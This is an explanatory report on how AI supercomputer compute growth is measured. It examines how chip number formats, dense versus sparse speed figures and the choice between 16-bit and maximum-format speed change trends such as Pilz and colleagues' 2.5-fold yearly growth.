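# Measuring growth in AI compute: how the choice of precision, performance metric and threshold affects the trend

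## What is measured and how growth is expressed

AI compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence models. Researchers usually express its growth as a yearly multiple. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the speed of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to March 2025, doubling about every nine months. An AI supercomputer, also called a GPU cluster, is a large set of AI chips on one campus that can support training large models.

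The figure of 2.5 depends on four choices. Pilz and colleagues measure speed for calculations on 16-bit numbers. They use the theoretical peak, the maximum speed that chip makers advertise, rather than the speed a system reaches on real work. They fit the trend to systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they became operational, and they start the trend in January 2019. Other choices can give other numbers. Pilz and colleagues also report 2.7 a year for the leading systems that companies own and 1.9 for those of governments and universities.

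Governments use these trends to judge their country's standing in AI and to plan electricity grids, since the largest systems now draw hundreds of megawatts. Forecasters extrapolate them. Epoch AI, the research organisation that maintains the study's dataset, uses growth in compute to examine whether developers can keep scaling up their models.

### Operations, rates and totals

An operation is one elementary step of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Computers usually store non-whole numbers in floating-point form, a binary version of scientific notation, and an operation on such numbers is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Harder steps count for more; on a slide at Netlib, an online repository of mathematical software, a division or square root counts as four operations and a logarithm as eight. AI training consists largely of multiplying matrices, in which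 the chip repeatedly multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running sum. Many chips do both steps in the time of one, but the pair still counts as two operations.

FLOP is a total number of floating-point operations, and FLOP/s is the number performed per second. Training a particular model takes a certain total, so a faster system finishes sooner. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus, a system the company xAI built in Memphis, could finish the two-week training run of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in under two hours. The essay series *Transformative AI and Compute* classes the petaflop/s-day as a quantity of operations, although its name looks like a rate. It equals 10^15 operations per second for one day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations. For chips that also work with integers, the broader term is OP/s, which means operations per second of any kind.

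Totals and rates can grow at different paces. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the total compute behind the largest AI models grew 4.2-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, well above 2.5-fold. One reason is that the length of the largest training runs also grew, by 1.4-fold a year. Another is that companies, which carry out nearly all of these runs, expanded their systems faster than governments did.

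### The speed of a system

Companies have little reason to run a standard speed test on their AI supercomputers and publish the result, so analysts work from the parts list. The rule in Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) is a multiplication:

system speed = number of chips × theoretical peak speed per chip

Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was the leading AI supercomputer of 2019. It had 27,648 Nvidia V100 chips, six in each of its 4,608 nodes (linked computers). TOP500, which ranks the world's supercomputers, lists the V100's 16-bit speed as 125 trillion floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), which gives a total of about 3.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2018) stated a slightly lower total of 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 119 trillion per chip.

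Colossus led in March 2025 with 200,000 chips, probably 150,000 Nvidia H100s and 50,000 of the newer H200s. Each performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a total of 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s. The chip count is also uncertain, because xAI's web page *Our gigafactory of compute* lists 200,000 in one place and 180,000 in another. The lower count would give 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

On these figures, Colossus is 57 times as fast as Summit. (A footnote in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gives Summit's speed as 3.5 × 10^19, a misprint that contradicts the paper's figure of "over 50 times".) Colossus has since lost the lead. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page named Colossus 2, the successor to Colossus, as the world's largest AI data centre.

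### Growth factors and doubling times

If speed rises from P₁ to P₂ over t years, the yearly growth factor is

r = (P₂ / P₁)^(1/t)

The step from Summit to Colossus was a 57-fold increase over the 6.17 years from January 2019 to March 2025, which gives 57^(1/6.17), or growth of about 1.9 times a year (calculated here). The published figure of 2.5 is much higher because Pilz and colleagues fitted a line to 57 systems rather than comparing two record holders. They note that several large machines of 2017 and 2018 stood well above the later trend, and Summit dates from 2018.

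The fit works on logarithms. A quantity that grows by a constant factor each year traces a straight line when the analyst plots its logarithm against the date:

log₁₀ P = a + b·t

The slope b gives the growth factor, r = 10^b. For a growth factor of 2.5 per year, b is about 0.40. The intercept a sets the height of the line and does not affect the growth rate.

A doubling time carries the same information as a growth factor. After m months the quantity has grown by r^(m/12). Setting this equal to 2 and solving for m gives

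doubling time in months = 12 · ln 2 / ln r

The table applies the formula to four growth factors, and both middle columns were calculated for this report. The last factor comes from Epoch AI, which reported in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity in a single AI data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024.

| Growth factor per year | Doubling time | Growth over six years | An example |
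|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 13.0 months | 47-fold | Leading government and university systems, Pilz and colleagues |
| 2.5 | 9.1 months | 244-fold | All leading systems, 16-bit speed, Pilz and colleagues |
| 3.0 | 7.6 months | 729-fold | Leading company systems, fastest available format, Pilz and colleagues |
| 3.3 | 7.0 months | 1,290-fold | Largest single data centre since August 2024, Epoch AI |

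Growth factors that look close together part company quickly. The gap between 1.9 and 2.5 amounts to a factor of five after six years.

Equal growth factors can describe different things. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI (2026) also arrived at a growth factor of 2.5 a year, but for the combined computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter since 2024. That figure would be the same whether buyers put the chips into a few giant systems or thousands of small ones.

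### Why growth factors multiply and constant errors cancel

A system's speed is its number of chips multiplied by the speed per chip, so its growth factor is the product of the growth factors of those two quantities. Pilz and colleagues found that each grew 1.6-fold a year in leading systems, which means they contributed about equally to the growth in total speed. The product of the two factors is 2.56, close to the paper's unrounded figure of 2.54 for total speed.

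The same split holds between Summit and Colossus. The chip count rose 7.2-fold and the speed per chip 7.9-fold, which multiply to the factor of 57 (calculated here). Individual systems owed their speed much more to one factor than the other. China's Sunway OceanLight, the leader in June 2021, had about 108,000 processors, each performing only about 55 trillion operations per second. Meta's GenAI 2024a, the leader in June 2024, had fewer chips than Summit (24,576 H100s) but was seven times as fast.

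Speed per chip rose in steps as buyers moved from one Nvidia generation to the next. The V100 supplied more than 90 per cent of installed performance in the dataset between 2019 and 2021, the A100 was the most common chip by 2023, and the H100 passed half of the total by July 2024. The 1.6-fold annual growth in speed per chip is faster than for AI chips in general, whose 16-bit speed improved about 1.38-fold a year. Pilz and colleagues attribute the difference to builders of leading systems mostly buying leading chips.

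Multiplication also determines which errors matter. Suppose every speed in a dataset is wrong by the same factor c, perhaps because all makers overstate their chips by a third, or because the analyst converts speeds into another unit with a slightly wrong conversion factor. On the logarithmic plot, each point moves up or down by the same distance:

log₁₀ (cP) = (a + log₁₀ c) + b·t

The intercept changes and the slope does not. Every system's stated speed is wrong and the growth rate is still right.

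An error that changes over time affects the measured growth rate. Suppose the stated speeds were accurate in January 2019 and twice the true values by March 2025, with the error growing steadily in between. The error would grow by a factor of 2^(1/6.17), or about 1.12, a year, and true growth of 2.5 times a year would appear as 2.8 times (calculated here). A doubtful choice of format, unit or performance measure therefore distorts the growth rate only to the extent that its error differs between early and late systems, however large the error is.

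The same rule applies to dates. Pilz and colleagues expect most of their start dates to be a few weeks to a few months late, since owners often announce a system some time after it begins work. If the delay was about as long in 2019 as in 2025, it shifts the whole trend line later without changing its slope.

### How the dataset was built

Pilz and colleagues found no comprehensive public dataset of AI supercomputers. The TOP500 list depends on voluntary submissions and ranks machines on a test in 64-bit arithmetic, which is far more precise than AI training needs. Commercial databases are not public and focus on current systems. The researchers therefore compiled their own dataset from public sources.

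The researchers first ran automated Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster". The searches covered January 2019 to March 2025 in 12-day windows, with further searches by country and year. OpenAI's GPT-4o extracted the names and chip counts of any systems mentioned on the web pages. More than 20,000 websites yielded about 2,500 possible systems, which the researchers checked by hand. To qualify, a system needed at least 1 per cent of the speed of the fastest AI supercomputer in operation when that system began operating.

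Other entries came from the TOP500 list and from published reports on notable AI models, which sometimes describe the training hardware. TOP500 gives the number of accelerator cores in a machine but often leaves out the number of chips. For those machines, the researchers divided the core count by the known number of cores per chip. They tested this method on systems whose chip counts they already knew.

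The full collection held 825 entries. Pilz and colleagues then removed:

- 99 entries outside their definition, 85 of which were too slow
- 92 possible duplicates
- 36 entries that were not clearly a single system on one site
- 15 entries with weak evidence
- 113 systems that owners had planned but not yet put into operation

That left 470 systems, which cover an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Of these, 389 began operating in 2019 or later, and 57 of the 389 ranked among the world's ten fastest at the time. The growth factor of 2.5 comes from those 57.

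## Number formats and how they change a chip's speed

The growth factor of 2.5 is based only on chips' speeds for 16-bit numbers, but the same chips run at different speeds in other formats. An Nvidia H100 can perform 67 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers, 989 trillion on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Developers moved AI training from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers in the late 2010s and have since begun moving to 8-bit numbers. Measuring the trend in a single format leaves out the speed they gained by switching, but using the fastest format can include speed that nobody was using yet.

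### How a chip stores a number

A bit is a single 0 or 1. Floating-point formats divide a number's bits into three parts. The sign is one bit that marks the number as positive or negative. The exponent is a power of two that sets the scale, and the fraction holds the digits:

value = (−1)^sign × 1.fraction × 2^(exponent − bias)

The bias is a constant that lets the exponent cover negative powers as well as positive ones. The 1 before the point needs no bit of its own, because a non-zero number in binary scientific notation always starts with 1. (Formats make an exception for values very close to zero.)

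The number 5.3, for example, is 1.325 × 2². Between 1 and 2, a format with three fraction bits can hold only multiples of one-eighth, so it rounds 1.325 to 1.375, and 5.3 becomes 5.5. Extra exponent bits widen a format's range, and extra fraction bits reduce rounding error. The last column of the table was calculated for this report.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | 5.3 becomes |
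|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 5.3000002 |
| TF32 | 8 | 10 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 5.3008 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 5.3008 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 5.3125 |
| FP8, E5M2 version | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 5 |
| FP8, E4M3 version | 4 | 3 | 448 | 5.5 |
| INT8 | none | whole numbers | 127 | 5 |
| FP4 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| INT4 | none | whole numbers | 7 | 5 |

FP16 takes half the space of FP32 but has a much narrower range. Anything smaller than about 0.00000003 becomes zero, and many gradients, the corrections that training applies to a model's weights, are that small. BF16, which Google designed, keeps the range of FP32 but holds only two or three significant decimal digits. TF32, which Nvidia introduced with the A100, combines the range of FP32 with the accuracy of FP16. It speeds up arithmetic but doesn't save space, because each number still occupies 32 bits in memory.

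FP8 comes in two versions, named after their numbers of exponent and fraction bits. E4M3 is more accurate, and developers commonly use it for weights. E5M2 has a wider range, which suits gradients.

INT8 has no exponent, so its values are evenly spaced from −128 to 127, and software must multiply them by a scale factor to represent other numbers. A single very large value makes the steps between numbers larger, which can round many small values to zero. If the largest number in a set is 1,000, for example, each step is worth about 7.9, and every number below about 3.9 becomes zero (calculated here).

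The problem is worse with 4 bits, which allow only sixteen different codes. FP4 has the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives. Chip makers compensate by giving small blocks of numbers their own scale factors. In NVFP4, Nvidia's version, every 16 values share an 8-bit scale factor, according to Nvidia's *Inside NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra*, and the whole set has a further 32-bit factor. The shared factor adds half a bit per value, so each number takes up 4.5 bits, which is consistent with Nvidia's statement that NVFP4 needs about 1.8 times less memory than FP8. Nvidia also reports that finished models run in NVFP4 with accuracy often within about 1 per cent of FP8.

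### Why fewer bits allow more operations

A circuit multiplies two numbers much as a person does by hand, combining every digit of one with every digit of the other. Including the leading 1, an FP32 number has 24 binary digits to combine, an FP16 number has 11 and an E4M3 number has 4, so one multiplication takes 576, 121 or 16 single-bit products (calculated here). If the chip only had to compute these products, halving the bits in a format would more than quadruple the speed possible from a given area of silicon. But the chip also has to handle exponents and add up the products, and it usually keeps the running sum in a longer format, so the rest of the circuit shrinks much less.

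Moving data sets a tighter limit, because memory and wiring carry a fixed number of bits at a time and so can deliver twice as many 8-bit numbers as 16-bit ones. Chipmakers often design the arithmetic to match this ratio. The chip-analysis site xpu.pub infers that Ironwood, the seventh generation of Google's TPU line of AI chips, fits two 8-bit multiplications onto each 16-bit data path. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026) report in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* that adding 4-bit arithmetic doubled the throughput of the next generation's matrix unit. They add that shorter numbers save energy on data movement and let larger parts of a model fit in the chip's local memory.

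The move away from FP32 also brought a speed gain from new circuits, separate from the gain from using fewer bits. In 2017 the V100 introduced tensor cores, which multiply small matrices in a single instruction instead of handling one pair of numbers at a time. According to a comparison on the hardware news site Wccftech, the V100's ordinary circuits perform 15.7 trillion operations per second in FP32 and 31.4 trillion in FP16, while its tensor cores reach 125 trillion in FP16. Halving the number of bits therefore accounts for a factor of two in the eightfold gain, and the tensor cores account for a factor of four.

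### Chip speeds by format

The next table gives dense speeds, which exclude any speedup from skipping zeros, in trillions of operations per second. The Nvidia figures come from data sheets and product pages for the V100 (2019), the A100, the H100, the HGX platform (which covers the B200 and B300) and the Vera Rubin NVL72. Rubin is the generation Nvidia was selling in late 2026. The V100's INT8 speed comes from Wccftech, and Rubin's INT8 speed comes from the HGX page. The TPU figures come from Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*, and the AMD figures come from AMD's MI250X page. Where a source gives only a sparse figure or a total for eight chips, the table shows a dense, per-chip value calculated from it. A dash means that these sources list no speed.

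| Chip | FP32 | TF32 | FP16 or BF16 | FP8 | INT8 | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 15.7 | – | 125 | – | 62 | – |
| A100 | 19.5 | 156 | 312 | – | 624 | 1,248 |
| H100 | 67 | 495 | 989 | 1,979 | 1,979 | – |
| B200 | 75 | 1,125 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 4,500 | 9,000 |
| B300 | 75 | 1,125 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 188 | 13,500 |
| Rubin | 130 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 17,500 | 250 | 35,000 |
| Google TPU7x | – | – | 2,307 | 4,614 | – | – |
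| AMD MI250X | 47.9 | – | 383 | – | 383 | 383 |

The 4-bit speeds are for INT4 on the A100 and MI250X and for FP4 on the other chips. B200 chips run somewhat faster in Nvidia's large racks than in its eight-chip servers. Nvidia's GB200 page lists 20,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second for a pair of chips, or 10,000 trillion per chip instead of 9,000 trillion.

On chips from the A100 to the B200, speed doubles each time the number of bits is halved below TF32. This pattern doesn't hold at either end of the table. The V100 is slower at 8 bits than at 16 because its tensor cores accept only FP16, so INT8 work runs on its ordinary circuits at 62 trillion operations per second. A slide deck hosted by the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, ALCF (2021), contrasts the V100's single tensor-core format with the A100's seven.

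AMD's MI250X runs no faster in formats shorter than 16 bits. Each of its compute units performs 1,024 operations per clock cycle in both FP16 and INT8, according to a presentation by AMD (2024). Its successor, the MI300X, performs 2,048 in FP16 and 4,096 in INT8. As a result, the MI300X is 3.4 times as fast as the MI250X in FP16 and 6.8 times as fast in INT8. Google's two TPUs before Ironwood, the v5p and the v6e, likewise have the same listed speed in FP8 as in BF16.

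With the B300, Nvidia raised dense 4-bit speed by half, left 16-bit and FP8 speeds unchanged, and cut INT8 speed to about one twenty-fourth of the B200's. An analyst who measured progress in INT8 would conclude that Nvidia's chips had become much slower. Rubin departs from the rule in the other direction. Its FP8 speed is 4.4 times its 16-bit speed, because Nvidia raised FP8 speed 3.9-fold over the B200 and 16-bit speed only 1.8-fold.

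A format's number of bits does not always predict its speed. Nvidia's recent chips run FP6, a 6-bit format, at the same speed as FP8, while AMD's MI350 brochure lists FP6 at the speed of FP4, which is twice as fast as FP8. The same format can also have two listed speeds on one chip. Nvidia's Rubin performs 130 trillion operations per second on its FP32 circuits, but the HGX page also lists 400 trillion for FP32 matrix multiplication, which Rubin reaches by emulating FP32 on its tensor cores.

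### Dense and sparse figures

Many weights in a trained model are close to zero, and developers can often set some of them to exactly zero with little harm. The A100 was the first Nvidia chip to exploit this. If two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, its tensor cores skip them and finish in half the time, so Nvidia quotes twice the speed. Nvidia's technical article on the A100 calls the doubled figures "effective" speeds. The chip does not perform the extra operations, and a model whose weights do not fit the pattern gets no benefit.

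Makers do not present the dense and sparse figures consistently. The A100 data sheet lists both for FP16, 312 and 624 trillion operations per second. The H100 page gives only the sparse figure, 1,979 trillion, marked with an asterisk. Mistaking it for the dense figure would put Colossus at 4.0 × 10^20 operations per second in 16-bit formats instead of 2.0 × 10^20 (calculated here).

The choice between dense and sparse speeds affects the growth rate because some chips, such as the V100, have no sparse mode to double their speed. A dataset that listed 125 trillion operations per second for the V100 and the sparse speed of 1,979 trillion for the H100 would have no error from this source in 2019 but would overstate speeds by a factor of two by 2025. Pilz and colleagues avoid this error by counting dense speeds throughout.

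Halving a chip's sparse speed no longer always gives its dense speed. The B300's 4-bit speed is 18,000 trillion operations per second sparse and 13,500 trillion dense, a ratio of 1.33. Rubin's figures are 50,000 trillion and 35,000 trillion. The B300 also has the same sparse 4-bit speed as the B200, so an analyst who uses sparse figures will miss the B300's improvement in 4-bit arithmetic entirely. ServeTheHome reports that at the Hot Chips conference in 2026, Nvidia presented Rubin's version of the sparsity shortcut as more general than the earlier one for NVFP4.

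Advertised comparisons sometimes mix sparse and dense figures. Nvidia claims on its HGX page that a Rubin server produces ten times as much model output as a B200 server. According to a note, the comparison uses sparse NVFP4 for Rubin and dense NVFP4 for the B200. Rubin's theoretical peak is 5.6 times the B200's on that basis, but 3.9 times if both figures are dense (calculated here).

Other comparisons mix formats. In one article, Nvidia describes the B300's generation as 7.5 times as fast as the H100, comparing 15,000 trillion operations per second in NVFP4 with 2,000 trillion in FP8. It also lists 5,000 trillion for the newer chip in FP8, so the newer chip is 2.5 times as fast in the same format, and the change of format accounts for the remaining factor of three.

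### How fast chips improve in each format

Chip speed grew more quickly in 16-bit formats than in FP32. The chip trends that Pilz and colleagues cite, from work by Robi Rahman and by Marius Hobbhahn and colleagues at Epoch AI, are:

- 1.28-fold a year in FP32, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.24 to 1.32
- 1.38-fold a year in FP16, with an interval of 1.28 to 1.48

These rates correspond to doubling every 2.8 and 2.2 years (calculated here). The intervals overlap slightly, so the size of the difference is somewhat uncertain. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman (2024) had earlier estimated 16-bit growth at 36 per cent a year and described the trend in 32-bit speed as similar. Epoch AI still maintains the underlying dataset, which covered more than 180 chips in November 2026, according to its *AI chips* page.

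Nvidia's best chips show a wider gap between FP32 and 16-bit growth. From the V100 in 2017 to the Rubin in 2026, FP32 speed rose 8.3-fold, or 1.26-fold a year, while 16-bit speed rose 32-fold, or 1.47-fold a year (annual rates calculated here). Nvidia used most of its extra transistors for tensor cores, which do not handle ordinary FP32.

The gap widens again if the analyst uses each chip's fastest format, which is FP16 for the V100 and NVFP4 for Rubin. By this measure, speed rose 280-fold over nine years, or 1.87-fold a year. Speed in 16-bit arithmetic rose 32-fold, and the remaining factor of 8.75 is how much faster Rubin runs 4-bit arithmetic than 16-bit. The change of format therefore multiplied the annual growth factor by 1.27.

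Switching to a lower-precision format gives a one-off gain in speed. Epoch AI has estimated that going from ordinary FP32 to INT8 on tensor cores makes a chip about 12 times as fast on average. If developers made the switch over six years, it would multiply the annual growth factor by about 1.5 during those years and have no effect on growth afterwards (calculated here). The gain also varies widely between chips. In the table, INT8 is 4 times as fast as FP32 on the V100, 32 times on the A100, 60 times on the B200 and only 2.5 times on the B300. Developers also cannot keep halving the number of bits, because two halvings reduce a 4-bit number to a single bit.

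### When training changed format

AI developers get these gains only when they train in the shorter formats. Pilz and colleagues cite *Mixed Precision Training* (2017), by Paulius Micikevicius and colleagues, as an early example of the move to 16 bits. The method does matrix multiplications in FP16 and keeps a master copy of the weights in FP32. The copy is necessary because training changes weights in tiny steps. Just above 1, neighbouring FP16 values are about 0.001 apart, so adding 0.0001 to a weight of 1 would leave it unchanged. In FP32 the gap is about 0.0000001, so the small steps can accumulate.

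Some gradients were also too small for FP16 to represent, so Micikevicius and colleagues multiplied the model's error by a large constant before calculating the gradients. This brought the gradients into FP16's range, and they divided them by the same constant before updating the weights. BF16 made this step largely unnecessary because it has the same range as FP32.

The H100 brought FP8 to Nvidia's tensor cores in 2022. The best-known large model with a published account of FP8 training is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes using FP8 for most of the matrix multiplications in training the model, which has 671 billion weights. DeepSeek kept several sensitive parts of the model in BF16 or FP32, including the attention calculation, which relates the words of a text to one another. It also stored the master weights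 in FP32, and it moved partial sums to FP32 at regular intervals because the tensor cores did not add them precisely enough. In tests on two smaller models, the training error with FP8 stayed within 0.25 per cent of the error with BF16.

Research on 4-bit training followed in 2025. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, Nvidia reported training a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). This model and one trained in FP8 both scored about 62.6 per cent on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Nvidia left about 15 per cent of the large matrix layers in BF16 because training entirely in NVFP4 was unstable. In December 2025, Nvidia said it was using NVFP4 to train the two larger models of its Nemotron 3 family.

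The share of work left in a longer format matters more as the short formats get faster. On Rubin, NVFP4 is 8.75 times as fast as BF16. If 15 per cent of the operations stay in BF16, the whole calculation runs only about four times as fast as it would entirely in BF16 (calculated here):

1 / (0.15 + 0.85 / 8.75) ≈ 4.0

More than half of the running time is then spent on the 15 per cent. A system's 4-bit speed overstates how much faster such a training run can be, even if the chips reach their theoretical peak in both formats.

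By 2026, chipmakers were designing and selling chips with 4-bit training in mind. Nvidia lists a separate NVFP4 training speed for Rubin, and Gupta and Mugazambi present the 4-bit TPU 8t as a chip for large-scale pre-training, the first and longest stage of training a model. These specifications show what the hardware can do, but not which formats OpenAI, Anthropic or Google use for their largest models.

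Pilz and colleagues could not determine when 8-bit training became widespread, because developers usually do not report the formats they use. The published cases are a weak guide to the rest of the industry, because DeepSeek and Nvidia each had reason to publicise the technique. Other developers may have adopted it earlier and kept it private, or not adopted it at all. An analyst who counts 8-bit speed from the H100's launch would date the same doubling more than two years earlier than one who counts it from the DeepSeek-V3 report.

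## 16-bit speed or the fastest available format

Pilz and colleagues had no reliable date for the spread of 8-bit training, so they could not measure each system in the format its owner used. They considered two substitutes: 16-bit OP/s, a system's theoretical peak in 16-bit formats, and Max OP/s, the highest of its theoretical peaks in 32-, 16- and 8-bit formats. The two figures are equal for a system of V100s, because FP16 is the V100's fastest format. Max OP/s is twice the 16-bit figure for a system of A100s or H100s, because those chips run 8-bit arithmetic at double their 16-bit speed.

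For all leading systems together, the choice hardly affects the growth rate, which is 2.54x a year in 16-bit OP/s and 2.55x in Max OP/s. For company-owned systems, however, switching from 16-bit to Max OP/s raises the rate from 2.69x to 3.00x. The choice also affects how much of the growth seems to come from better chips and how much from buying more of them.

### The drawbacks of each measure

Pilz and colleagues explain in an appendix that Max OP/s makes some systems of the early 2020s look more powerful than they were in practice. It uses the 8-bit speed for a cluster of A100s, although few developers trained models in 8 bits at the time. That speed is also for INT8, whereas the best-documented 8-bit training runs used FP8, which Nvidia's tensor cores did not support until the H100.

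New formats tend to spread slowly. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) used a language model to search the technical reports and code of 837 notable AI models, and identified the training format of 272. FP16 and BF16 each reached half of new models in about three years and became the default within five. FP8 training was only emerging in May 2025, and would become standard around 2028 if it followed the same pattern. The largest systems may have switched earlier than this suggests, because the first models to use a new format tended to have unusually large training runs, and many of the best-known recent models have no published format.

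Max OP/s is also a problem for forecasts because part of its growth comes from the switch to 8 bits. Extending the trend assumes that formats will keep shrinking, and Pilz and colleagues make no claim about whether they will.

Counting only 16-bit OP/s leaves out the speed that developers gained by training in FP8. DeepSeek trained a large model in FP8, and the Kempner Institute's *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats* mentions reports that Meta's Llama 4 and Cohere's Command A were trained in it too. According to *Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8* (2025), training in MXFP8, a variant of FP8 that Nvidia's Blackwell chips support, can match the accuracy of BF16 if developers choose the right 8-bit version and round numbers carefully.

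Lower-precision formats can increase training speed by less than they increase theoretical peak. Nvidia trained Llama 3 8B, a small language model, on its GB200 system in several formats. Each chip performed 1,165 trillion operations per second in BF16 and 1,547 trillion in FP8, a 1.33-fold gain, although FP8 has twice the theoretical peak. NVFP4 was 1.59 times as fast as BF16, although its theoretical peak is four times as high. Some of the shortfall arose because the FP8 run kept its first and last layers in BF16 and the NVFP4 run kept its last four layers in BF16.

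Pilz and colleagues chose 16-bit OP/s for their trends and forecasts because it mostly agrees with Max OP/s. They say they discuss Max OP/s "whenever it converges", presumably a typo for "diverges". They have a 16-bit speed for 92 per cent of the systems in their analysis and Max OP/s for 96 per cent. The rest either lack speed data or have only a 64-bit figure. Measuring everything in 8 bits would have left them with far less data, since Epoch AI's documentation lists an 8-bit speed for only 237 of 482 records, or 49 per cent.

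They did use Max OP/s for the dataset's entry threshold of 1 per cent of the leading system's speed. In March 2025, a new system of AMD MI250X chips, which are no faster at 8-bit than at 16-bit, would have needed about 10,300 of them to qualify. If the rule had used 16-bit speed, about 5,200 would have been enough (calculated here). The choice of metric affects which small systems enter the dataset but not the growth rate of the leading ones, which are far above the threshold.

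### The published rates

The next table gives the yearly growth in speed that Pilz and colleagues found using each measure, with 90 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Measure | All leading systems | Leading company systems |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit OP/s | 2.54 (2.35–2.74) | 2.69 (2.47–2.92) |
| 8-bit OP/s, from July 2021 | 2.60 (2.31–2.93) | 3.17 (2.78–3.61) |
| Max OP/s | 2.55 (2.34–2.78) | 3.00 (2.76–3.27) |

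Rounding can make the growth rates for all leading systems look further apart than they are. Epoch AI's web page gives 2.5x a year for 16-bit speed and 2.6x for the fastest available format, but the unrounded rates differ by only 0.01.

The 8-bit trend covers a shorter period than the others because Pilz and colleagues started it only once 50 systems in their dataset supported 8-bit arithmetic. Comparing it with the other trends therefore doesn't show the effect of format alone. For company systems, total performance grew 3.17-fold a year in the 8-bit trend and 2.69-fold in the 16-bit trend. Speed per chip grew at almost the same rate in both (1.48-fold and 1.50-fold), so the whole difference comes from faster growth in the number of chips (2.14-fold and 1.82-fold).

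One would expect that result if most chips in the 8-bit sample run 8-bit arithmetic at twice their 16-bit speed, since a constant factor leaves the slope unchanged.

### Why the totals agree for all leading systems

The rates of 2.54 and 2.55 look like evidence that the choice of measure makes no difference. But the paper's rates for chips, cost and power tell another story:

| Growth per year | All leading, 16-bit OP/s | All leading, Max OP/s | Company, 16-bit OP/s | Company, Max OP/s |
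|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.60 (1.45–1.78) | 1.46 (1.29–1.64) | 1.82 (1.66–2.00) | 1.83 (1.65–2.03) |
| Speed per chip | 1.60 (1.49–1.71) | 1.77 (1.62–1.94) | 1.50 (1.44–1.57) | 1.65 (1.55–1.76) |
| Hardware cost | 1.92 (1.76–2.11) | 1.76 (1.58–1.97) | 2.06 (1.88–2.26) | 2.05 (1.86–2.26) |
| Speed per dollar | 1.36 (1.29–1.42) | 1.51 (1.43–1.60) | 1.33 (1.28–1.39) | 1.47 (1.41–1.54) |
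| Power | 1.95 (1.77–2.15) | 1.78 (1.60–1.99) | 2.16 (1.98–2.35) | 2.16 (1.96–2.37) |
| Energy efficiency | 1.34 (1.25–1.43) | 1.51 (1.39–1.63) | 1.27 (1.23–1.31) | 1.40 (1.34–1.46) |

A system's chip count, cost and power requirement do not depend on the format used to state its speed. Yet for all leading systems, growth in each of these is 8 to 9 per cent lower with Max OP/s than with 16-bit speed (calculated here), so the two trends must be based on different sets of systems. During the study period, 57 systems entered the world's top ten ranked by 16-bit speed, and 59 entered the top ten ranked by Max OP/s. The two sets may differ by more than two systems, since each could include some that the other lacks.

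The fit includes fewer than 60 systems, so a few changes can produce a difference of this size. For example, adding three systems near the start of the period would be enough if each had roughly six to eight times as many chips as the trend line predicts (this report's calculation). Pilz and colleagues do not trace the difference to particular systems.

Changing the measure also raises growth in speed per chip, speed per dollar and energy efficiency by 11 to 13 per cent. In the total, this almost exactly offsets the slower growth in the number of chips. The agreement between 2.54 and 2.55 is therefore partly coincidence, and another selection of systems might not reproduce it.

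Among company systems, the number of chips, cost and power grow at nearly the same rate with both measures. The change of systems therefore matters little, and the company figures are the better guide to the effect of the change of format alone. With Max OP/s, speed per chip grows about 10 per cent faster and total speed about 12 per cent faster.

The overlap between the confidence intervals for 2.69 and 3.00 doesn't mean the difference is probably chance, because both trends use largely the same systems, with the same chip counts and opening dates. An error in a chip count therefore pushes both rates in the same direction. Most of the difference comes from the chip makers' stated speeds, which are known much more exactly than the number of chips in a private data centre.

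An analyst who looks only at total speed will miss these differences, because it grows at a similar rate in both measures. Energy efficiency improved by 34 per cent a year in 16-bit OP/s and by 51 per cent in Max OP/s. Over six years, those rates amount to improvements of 5.8-fold and 11.9-fold (calculated here), so estimates of how much electricity a given amount of computing will need depend heavily on which measure is used.

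### How the measure changes the ranking

The choice of measure can change which system counts as the world's fastest. The table gives speeds in units of 10^19 operations per second, calculated for this report from chip counts and chip speeds. The figures for Microsoft's GPT-4 cluster follow from Epoch AI's statement that Frontier, a system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had 92 per cent of the cluster's Max OP/s. That implied speed matches a cluster of 25,000 A100s.

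| System | Opened | Chips | 16-bit OP/s | Max OP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft GPT-4 cluster | before Frontier | about 25,000 A100s | 0.78 | 1.56 |
| Frontier | May 2022 | 37,632 MI250Xs | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| Tesla's H100 cluster | August 2023 | 10,000 H100s | 0.99 | 1.98 |
| Microsoft Azure Eagle | November 2023 | 14,400 H100s | 1.42 | 2.85 |
| Meta GenAI 2024a | March 2024 | 24,576 H100s | 2.43 | 4.86 |

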